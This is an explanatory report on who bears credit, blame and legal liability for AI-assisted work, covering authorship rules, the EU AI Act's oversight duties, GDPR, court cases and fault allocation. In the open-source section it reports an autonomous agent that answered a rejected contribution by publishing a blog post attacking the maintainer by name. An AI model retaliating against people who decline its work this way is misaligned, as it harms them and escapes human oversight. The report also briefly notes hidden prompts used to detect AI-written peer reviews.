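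The results support the asymmetry. Participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing unaided. Blame did not fall in any country, and it rose in Britain. Participants also gave more blame than credit overall, but they did so even when Robin wrote unaided, and Earp and colleagues caution that ratings of credit and blame may not be comparable. The changes from the unaided condition are therefore better evidence than the raw gap between blame and credit.

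Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment measured attitudes to careless users and does not show how much credit people would give to someone who had checked every claim. In the version with the personalised model, participants seem to have counted the effort that went into Robin's earlier writing, since Robin did no more work on this post than with the standard model.

Losing credit gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites earlier findings that people see AI users as less competent and less motivated, and that admitting to AI assistance can lead to harsher assessments. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) gives the example of an interview study of Chinese newsrooms by Xiao and others, in which journalists used AI widely for drafting, summarising and translating but were reluctant to tell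 colleagues in case they seemed lazy.

Disclosing AI use matters for oversight because editors check a story differently when they know a model summarised the sources. If a newsroom punishes people for disclosing AI use, fewer will disclose it and more errors will go unchecked. Ye recommends protecting people who disclose acceptable uses and judging them on whether they verified and understood the work.

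### Achievement gaps

In 2021, Danaher and Nyholm described an achievement gap, the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which work produces something valuable that no person can count as their achievement. On their account, an achievement is greater when the result is more valuable and when the person's contribution is larger, depends less on luck, takes more effort and is voluntary.

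Their opening example is Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to the AlphaGo program in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player was no longer at the top. For most workers the change is less dramatic. A paralegal who used to redraft contracts and now approves an AI system's revisions may help produce better contracts, but makes a smaller contribution to each.

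*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) separates a weak claim, that achievement gaps may appear, from a strong one, that automation may reduce opportunities for achievement overall. The paralegal's case supports only the weak claim, because the paralegal might spend the time saved negotiating with the other side, which is at least as much of an achievement. If the firm instead has the paralegal approve three times as many revisions, the strong claim looks more plausible.

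Achievement gaps also affect whether oversight is a job worth doing well. The claims handler gets no credit for a thousand correct letters but is reprimanded for a single wrong one. Employers can most easily improve this by giving overseers credit for the errors they catch, because the AI did not do that work.

### Who can be an author

According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), modern authorship identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame for it, and provides a basis for ownership rights. A single name used to serve all these purposes fairly well. With generative AI, the text may come from a model, which cannot take responsibility for it, and the person who can may have written very little.

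Scientific journals have given priority to whether an author can answer for the work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues apply the four authorship criteria recommended by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors to language models. A model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the research and by drafting the paper. It cannot approve the final version in the sense that makes a researcher accountable, and it cannot answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work. *Nature* and *Science* barred AI authors because they cannot meet this last criterion. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think papers should acknowledge substantial help from a model without listing it as an author. They did this themselves, attaching a record of their brainstorming with ChatGPT.

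These rules exclude authors who cannot answer for the work, but they do not ensure that the remaining authors can. Ye gives the example of peer review, where one reviewer may use AI to polish an assessment they reached independently, while another may submit a model's objections without being able to judge them. Both are formally responsible for their reports, but only the first can defend the claims in theirs.

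In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them to understand papers and polish text. The organisers used hidden prompts to detect violations of the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with reviews that seemed to break it. Ye points out that detecting AI use does not establish whether the reviewer could defend the review. Ye would instead identify the judgements that somebody must own, such as whether a paper is novel, and require the reviewer to be able to explain them, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between being able to produce something for a creative work and being able to judge why it belongs there.

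Journals could also list contributions instead of just authors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest exploring "contributorship" for AI-generated works. A mathematics paper, for example, could state separately who or what found the proof, who checked it and who will answer questions about it. Naming someone to answer questions matters even when a computer has verified every step, because somebody still has to explain the idea and confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

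### Contributions without a human contributor

Open-source software projects publish their code and accept improvements from strangers. Their rules are generally written for people who submit changes themselves and can answer questions about them. On 9 February 2026, an AI agent using the name crabby-rathbun, which ran on the autonomous-agent platform OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal two days later because the project does not allow contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of insecurity and gatekeeping.

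The agent also submitted a change to SymPy, an algebra library whose policy covered people using AI tools but not agents acting on their own. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the policies of six open-source organisations and found that only matplotlib and LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers) addressed agents acting on their own. SymPy, OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation assigned responsibility to "the contributor" without providing for cases where no human contributor exists. On 13 February, Manita proposed an amendment to SymPy's policy, which the project closed without adopting. The related issue was still open in early May.

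Matplotlib's ban worked for the code, which Shambaugh could reject, but it could not make anyone answer for the blog post. According to *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece in Undark by the bioethicist Adam Schiavi, the person who ran the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

That message is a poor way of taking responsibility. Shambaugh got an explanation, but he could not hold an anonymous person to an apology or a promise to prevent a repeat. The message is also a poor excuse, because the operator was the one who had provided so little oversight. Someone was probably at fault, even though the victim did not know who, so the case does not look like a true responsibility gap.

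Schiavi proposes that every agent acting in public should have a "human-of-record", a named person who authorises what it may do, can stop it at any time and remains answerable even if it exceeds its limits. This person differs from the claims handler in being able to stop the agent. A name would have helped Shambaugh, but many open-source contributors use pseudonyms, and a volunteer project cannot easily check who runs an account.

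LLVM's policy instead relies on contributors understanding what they submit. They must read and review anything a language model produces before asking others to look at it, and be able to answer questions about it during the review. Manita and Amari interpret this as answering without going back to the AI, and consider it more demanding than the human oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act. Answering questions is a better test of ownership than signing a declaration, because a person who has not understood the code will struggle to do it. But reviewers usually ask questions in writing, and an agent that can write the code can often write plausible answers too. If a change could do serious damage, a reviewer may need to speak to the contributor before accepting it.

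## What the law requires of human overseers

The oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act put no duty on an employee who checks AI output. The duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines both terms. A lawyer who works alone can be both deployer and overseer, but an employed paralegal is neither provider nor deployer. The paralegal's duties come from other sources, such as an employment contract or professional rules.

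### Articles 14 and 26

Both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy that includes the 2026 amendments, lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
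- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the first and third give the overseer epistemic access, and the last two give causal power. A provider can do little about an overseer's tiredness or motives, so those depend on the deployer. The provider may also leave some safeguards to the deployer if it identifies them before the sale. For example, it could state in the instructions that a second person should check certain outputs, and the deployer would then pay for that person.

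For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, so either of them can block a false match. The law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. They can otherwise organise their staff as they like, and the article sets no maximum workload or minimum time per decision.

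According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer may also take on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, even though the chatbot's provider had clearly excluded that use, would have to ensure that people could oversee the resulting system, as Article 14 requires. That could be very difficult for a company that cannot alter the underlying model.

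### The postponement

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

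Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, including those using new copies of the same system. If a vendor starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private employer that buys a copy in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Vendors of generative AI tend to replace the underlying model often, so many may lose the exemption, but it is unclear when a new model counts as a significant design change.

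Article 4 imposes a weaker duty, which already applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. If the law firm is in the EU, it must give the paralegal some help in understanding the contract assistant, but Article 4 does not require it to give the paralegal time or authority.

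### Everyday uses outside the high-risk rules

Annex III names eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and justice. Within each area, only the listed uses are high-risk, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. The list does not include most everyday work with generative AI, such as drafting emails, summarising meetings or writing advertisements. Reviewing a client's contract is not listed either, because the justice category covers systems that assist judicial authorities or people who resolve disputes outside court.

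The table draws on the draft guidelines, which are not binding, and on examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a client's contract | No | Not a listed use |
| Selecting job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
| Scoring an individual's credit | Yes | Credit scoring of people is listed |
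| Scoring a company from its balance sheet | No | The listed use covers only natural persons |
| Drafting the reasoning of a judgment | Yes | Helps a judge apply the law to the facts |
| Polishing the style of a finished judgment | No | Only improves work that a person has completed |
| Explaining deadlines on a court's website | No | Does not help a judge decide a case |

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their purpose, so a use can do serious harm and still be off the list, even if a missed contract clause could bankrupt a small business. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Software that writes a private insurer's refusal letters may therefore fall outside it, and Article 26 would then not help the claims handler who has to sign them.

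Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class because, in the Commission's view, a reviewer does not change what the system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the type of human involvement may help to show that a task qualifies, but no system that profiles people is exempt. The Commission would also assess linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so providers cannot avoid the class by splitting the work among several agents.

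General-purpose chatbots could fall under the rules because of how companies sell them. Under the draft guidelines, a system marketed as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption and warns that it may set a high bar. It seems fair to hold a company to its own advertising. But a company could respond by forbidding every listed high-risk use on paper, and customers who ignored the ban would then take on the provider's duties.

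### Nominal review and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

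The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, most of the decisions the lender's overloaded reviewer approves look automated, even though a person clicked on each proposal. If the lender records only the clicks, a borrower whose account it froze cannot find out whether anyone properly checked the decision.

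The EU Court of Justice considered a different kind of nominal decision-maker in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

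The judges were worried about a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This is close to the answerability gap that philosophers describe. The court dealt with it by treating SCHUFA, which could explain the score, as having made a decision.

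The judgment does not settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The ruling is also hard to apply to a language model that summarises a housing application without recommending anything. An official who reads only the summary may be relying on it as heavily as a lender relies on a score, but the model produces no score that could count as a decision. The law may also change, since the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported that negotiations on those amendments were continuing after the amendments to the AI Act became law.

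### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have held individual lawyers responsible for checking AI output. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales decided two cases together in a judgment known as *Ayinde*. In the first, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI improperly, and the court rejected her account. In the second, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

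The court held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources before relying on it, whether they did the research themselves or someone else did. The judges referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. They decided against contempt proceedings for the barrister, partly because she was so junior and there were open questions about who had supervised her. They told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so. Each lawyer therefore has a personal duty to check, and a junior lawyer's failure to do so does not excuse the people in charge.

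American courts take a similar view. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ordered a lawyer in February 2026 to pay $2,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations. The judges said that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse, and that the lawyer would probably have faced a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

A strict personal duty is fair here because the check is easy and the lawyer controls what goes into the document. Looking up 45 citations at three minutes each takes two and a quarter hours, and a case either exists or does not. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, but it is ordinary legal work. Imposing the same duty on the paralegal for clauses the AI assistant failed to flag would be fair only if the firm allowed time to read the whole contract.

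### Cars that nobody has to watch

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allocates responsibility in almost the opposite way. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it and ready to intervene immediately. If a car needs that monitoring, its driver remains responsible for driving it.

Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that must be reputable and financially sound and that remains responsible for how the car drives itself. Regulators can fine the company, and it is a crime to give them false safety information or withhold relevant information. The AI Act places no equivalent duty on a vendor to disclose a known weakness in a contract assistant, because the assistant is not high-risk.

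The person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge does not commit offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding. They must still remain fit to drive and meet duties that do not depend on steering, such as having insurance. The car can issue a "transition demand", a signal to take over within a set period. If they do not respond in time, they can again be guilty of driving offences.

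Air France 447's autopilot handed control to the pilots with no such notice. But it is hard to say how much notice is enough. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers more than 300 metres in ten seconds, and someone who has been reading may need longer than that to work out what is happening. If the notice is too short, the Act could recreate the moral crumple zone at the moment of handover. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not been able to test it.

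The two approaches are consistent, because each puts the duty on whoever can realistically prevent the error. A lawyer has time to look up a citation, but a passenger can't correct a steering error in half a second. Contract review could fit either approach. If a lawyer reads every contract, a personal duty makes sense. If the firm sells a cheaper service without that review, it would be more honest to tell clients so and hold the firm and the vendor responsible for the result. The car scheme also depends on a regulator testing the car before use, and nobody does this for contract assistants.

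### Objections to oversight duties

Ben Green objects that human oversight policies make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the official who checks it, even if that official cannot check it effectively. In their 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what role that person should play. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and being someone to hold accountable. These roles can conflict. An official who takes time to listen to each applicant cannot also check 300 files a day, and a person who is there mainly to be held accountable may have no power to correct errors.

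In a 2025 paper on automation bias in the AI Act, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this bias. They argue that it puts too little emphasis on the causes, including the system's design and the conditions of use, and that awareness is hard to enforce. The Pakistani trial supports their argument, since flawed advice misled even physicians with AI training. If the law treats a warning as sufficient, an employer can warn employees, keep their workload unchanged and blame them for ignoring the warning.

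Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 26 requires real authority and support as well as training. If an employer ordered staff to approve everything a high-risk system produced, the employer would be in breach, not the staff. The Act also has safeguards other than oversight. Article 14 describes oversight as dealing in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as accuracy, so a human reviewer does not make a poor system lawful.

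That is a good answer to the charge that the Act shifts legal responsibility onto staff. It gives employees less protection within a company, because an employer can breach Article 26 and still dismiss them. It also does not cover overseers of systems that are not high-risk, and it will not help anyone before December 2027.

AI agents raise another difficulty. Baum and colleagues point out that Article 14 is based on models of oversight in which a person can intervene at identifiable points. Their secretary agent has few such points. A stop button would work, but the power to override each message is of little use to someone who does not see it before it goes out. Baum and colleagues think setting an agent's terms in advance is arguably compatible with Article 14. That reading would be sensible if the overseer could also inspect what the agent did and change the terms. Otherwise, a provider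 could call any list of settings human oversight.

### Auditing an overseer's authority

Article 26 can make employers give overseers real authority only if someone can check whether they have it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart identifies who holds the job without showing whether that person can reject anything.

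Logs could show an auditor how little time an overloaded reviewer had for each decision. The auditor could also trace what happened to rejected outputs. If a reviewer overrode 40 recommendations in six months and managers reinstated 38 of them, the reviewer had little authority in practice. The number of overrides means little by itself, because a reviewer who never rejects anything may be overseeing an excellent system or may not be reading its outputs.

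The auditor could tell these apart by planting errors. If a reviewer caught 20 of 50, the detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. That is precise enough to show that the employer cannot rely on this check alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and this test comes closer to measuring that than a training certificate does. The paper also offers a template for documenting who monitors a system and who can intervene, which would give an auditor claims to test.

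The auditor would still need a standard to judge the result against. Article 26 requires "necessary" competence and support but does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. Providers that follow the EU's official technical standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding rules, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias. The standards could, for instance, require providers to test overseers under a realistic workload and publish the detection rate, so that deployers know how many overseers they need.

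Logs will miss some of the pressure on overseers to approve outputs. A manager who tells a claims handler to sign a letter or leave her job is unlikely to put it in writing, and the software will record only that she approved the letter. Auditors would have to interview overseers in confidence and ask when they last rejected an output and what happened to them afterwards.

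## Who is liable when several parties contributed to harm

Oversight duties are meant to prevent harm. If a regulator fines a company for breaching them, the money does not go to the person harmed. To recover the loss, the client in the contract case has to show that someone is liable for it. A court can decide that without settling who, if anyone, deserves moral blame, so a responsibility gap can remain open. If the court finds nobody liable, the client bears the loss.

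### Negligence

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what a claimant generally has to prove in an American negligence case: a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, a close enough legal connection to the injury, and damages. The law firm clearly owed its client a duty. Causation is harder to prove. If the other side would never have dropped the bad clause and the client would have signed anyway, the missing warning made no difference.

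The firm would have a weak defence if it argued that nobody could have predicted that the assistant would miss this clause in this contract. The harm usually only has to be of a foreseeable kind, and software that looks for clauses can obviously miss some. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose again that the assistant misses five bad clauses in 1,000 contracts a year, and that each costs a client $100,000. Paying someone $100 to spend an hour independently reading each contract would cost the firm $100,000 a year. A reader who caught 60% of the missed clauses would save clients about $300,000, so skipping the reading was careless. If each clause cost only $20,000, the saving would be $60,000 and the firm would have a better defence.

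Unpredictable output causes more trouble when the client tries to prove what happened. The vendor can run the contract through the system again in front of a judge, and the warning may well appear. Unless the firm kept a log, the client may then be unable to prove that the warning was missing the first time.

The client's case is weakest against the model company. The two never dealt with each other, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in such cases. The company could also deny that it had a duty to guard against missed clauses in particular.

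### Employer liability

An employer is generally liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. This rule suits human oversight quite well. If a paralegal's careless review of AI output harms a client, the client can claim from the law firm, which is probably insured, rather than from the paralegal, whose savings are seldom worth pursuing.

The doctrine is hard to apply if the paralegal was careful and only the AI assistant failed. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be negligent in law, and the firm has no careless employee to be liable for. The client may therefore be worse off than if a junior lawyer had done the review, because the firm would have to pay for the junior's careless mistake. When software makes the same mistake, the client has to prove that someone was careless in choosing, testing or checking it.

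One solution is to treat an AI system as an employee of the company that deploys it. Nguyen and colleagues present this argument without fully endorsing it. They cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for having to pay other defendants' shares as well. If courts treated AI the same way, any fault a jury assigned to the software would count as the fault of the company using it. Companies would also have less reason to replace staff with software to escape liability.

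A court would still need a way to decide when a software error counts as careless. It could ask whether a competent person who made the same error would have been careless. But AI systems sometimes make errors that no competent person would make, even when they do better overall. Under this test, a firm could be liable for a bizarre error even though its clients, taken together, were losing less money than before. That seems acceptable, since the firm keeps the savings and can insure against these rare errors.

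### Product liability in Europe

Product liability is a form of strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

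According to the Directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This rebuts Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, at least for compensation. A vendor that builds its product on free software developed outside any commercial activity can also be liable for defects in that software, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

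The recitals also help human overseers. Under them, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers have to expect some misuse, including lapses in concentration by people operating machinery. On that reasoning, a company that sells diagnostic software should expect tired doctors to accept some of the software's mistakes, and could not avoid paying an injured patient just by pointing to a manual that told the doctor to check.

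None of this helps the client in the contract case. The Directive compensates only natural persons, so a company cannot claim under it. An individual client's claim would also fail, because purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, but excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. Most harm from AI-assisted office work is financial and so falls outside the Directive, but a patient who took the wrong dose because of an automated follow-up message could have a claim.

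It is also hard to say when a language model is defective. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, the company could argue that everyone knows such models make mistakes. The patient could reply that nobody expects a hospital's message to contain a wrong dose. The patient has the better argument, because the test takes account of a product's intended purpose, and people rightly expect more of a medical system than of a general chatbot.

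A second European law might have helped the contract client. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases involving AI. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The client therefore has to rely on the contract with the firm and on national negligence law, and still faces the difficulties of proof that the proposal was meant to reduce.

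### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the client lost $100,000 and a court finds the vendor 98% at fault for concealing a weakness in the assistant, the firm 1% at fault for a slightly careless check, and the client 1% at fault for signing without reading the contract. Nguyen and colleagues use the same percentages to explain how American states divide such losses. Which state's rule applies matters little if everybody can pay, but a great deal if the vendor has gone bankrupt.

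| Rule | Client recovers if both can pay | Client recovers if the vendor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $99,000 ($98,000 from the vendor, $1,000 from the firm) | $1,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $99,000, all of it from the firm if the client prefers | $99,000 from the firm |
| Reallocation according to fault | $99,000 | $50,000 from the firm |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |

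Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, so the firm owes $1,000 even if the vendor cannot pay. Joint and several liability lets the client collect the full $99,000 from the firm, which can then try to recover $98,000 from the vendor. Contributory negligence, an old rule that a few states keep, bars any claimant who was even slightly at fault. Many states compromise, for example by barring claimants only if they were at least 50% at fault, or by making a defendant pay other defendants' shares only if it was at least 51% at fault.

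Joint and several liability fits the moral point that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. When somebody has to bear the cost of a bankruptcy, it also seems better that a wrongdoer bear it than an innocent victim. But this client was as much at fault as the firm, yet the firm would pay $99,000 and the client would lose $1,000.

Reallocation avoids that result by dividing the bankrupt vendor's $98,000 between the other two according to their fault. Each was 1% at fault, so each takes on $49,000 of the shortfall and bears $50,000 in total. This seems fairest, but it requires courts to tell 1% of the fault from 2%, which nobody can do reliably. If the judge had put the firm at 2% and the client at 1%, the firm would have to pay about $66,700.

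The EU Directive imposes joint and several liability within its scope. A patient harmed by software from two liable companies can claim full compensation from either, without having to work out which of them caused the error.

### Blaming the software

Companies have also tried to avoid liability by treating their software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

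Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

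The case is a useful early example but a weak precedent. Other courts do not have to follow the tribunal, and the chatbot may not have used generative AI, since Air Canada never explained what kind of software it was. The case was also easy, because the airline had written the correct policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. The chatbot had linked to that policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have had to check one part of the website against another. No employee had reviewed the answer, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much an overseer's approval affects anyone else's liability.

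California has turned the tribunal's main point into a statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Under this section, a developer cannot argue that the machine did it, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. The section also does not make anyone liable. The claimant still has to establish a claim, for instance by proving what the California Legislature's analysis of the bill calls a want of ordinary care or skill.

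The word "used" may be a problem for overseers. If the client sued the paralegal personally, the paralegal would be a defendant who had used AI, and so could not argue that the assistant missed the clause by itself. But the section permits evidence of other people's fault, so the paralegal could still show that the firm allowed no time to read the contract, which is the more important defence for an overseer.

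### Colorado's division between developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out how developers and deployers share liability. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in which automated technology materially influences who gets things like jobs, housing, loans or health care. If someone sues over one of these decisions under the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to.

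Suppose an employer in Denver buys software that ranks job applicants, the software discriminates against older people, and a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000. If the developer was 70% at fault and the employer 30%, they owe $70,000 and $30,000. The Act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may recover only $30,000.

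The Act is tougher on contracts between companies. Software vendors often ask customers to indemnify them, which means promising to cover any damages the vendor has to pay. Colorado voids such promises where they would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in the discrimination, though both sides can still buy insurance. The rule is sensible because a large developer could otherwise leave all the liability with small employers that cannot examine its software.

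The contract assistant falls outside the Act because it does not help decide anything about an individual. The Act also excludes tools used solely to summarise or draft material for human review of administrative processing. A housing office's summariser could therefore fall outside the Act even if it left out an applicant's disability and the official, who read nothing else, refused the application. The applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but might find it hard to prove discrimination by an official who never knew about the disability.

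### Mock jurors and the AI's share of the blame

In American courts, juries often decide what percentage of the fault each party bears. They cannot assign any to an AI system, so Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with the fault they want to assign to one. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four imaginary cases. In one, an AI system deleted files from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails about backups. In another, an editor gave an AI system an author's confidential manuscript, which then leaked.

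Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one. They blamed it much more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They assigned the AI some blame in about 40% of the judgments on the leaked manuscript, but in under 10% of those on a weight-loss plan where the company had done nothing to cause the harm.

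The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In the manuscript case, three people had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They each dealt with the AI's 15% differently.

| What the participant did with the AI's share | Victim | Company | User | Victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss |
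|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last participant even reduced the company's share, although the company's own AI had just dropped out of the case.

Nguyen and colleagues use "leakage" to mean blame shifting to the victim or user, and they measure it in two ways. If the company should take over all of the AI's blame, the second and third participants both leaked some of it, and leakage occurred in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI (71 of 97). If everyone's share may rise in proportion, only the third participant leaked blame, and the figure falls to 27% (26 of 95). The results differ only because the standard for comparison changed, since the participants' behavior was the same in both calculations.

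The lower figure is better evidence that people treat victims and users unfairly, because the higher one assumes that deployers should always answer for their AI, a point lawyers dispute. American courts also commonly use proportional shares when one party cannot pay. Both percentages exclude the three-quarters of judgments in which the AI got no blame. Across all 389 judgments that passed the checks, leakage occurred in about 18% by the first measure and 7% by the second. Some people might also have changed their answers because the researchers asked twice, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out.

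Even so, the result is worrying for overseers. The user in these cases is often the person closest to the AI's output, like the operator in a moral crumple zone. If jurors cannot blame the machine, some will blame that person instead.

In the last stage, the researchers explained how the law converts percentages of fault into damages and showed participants the amounts as they answered. People seldom changed their findings to get a particular result. Of 258 judgments, 10 (3.9%) crossed a threshold that mattered under the rule the participant had learned, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that had not learned about thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated almost the same explanation. Under a rule that bars claimants who are at least 50% at fault, that change would raise the victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss from nothing to $51,000.

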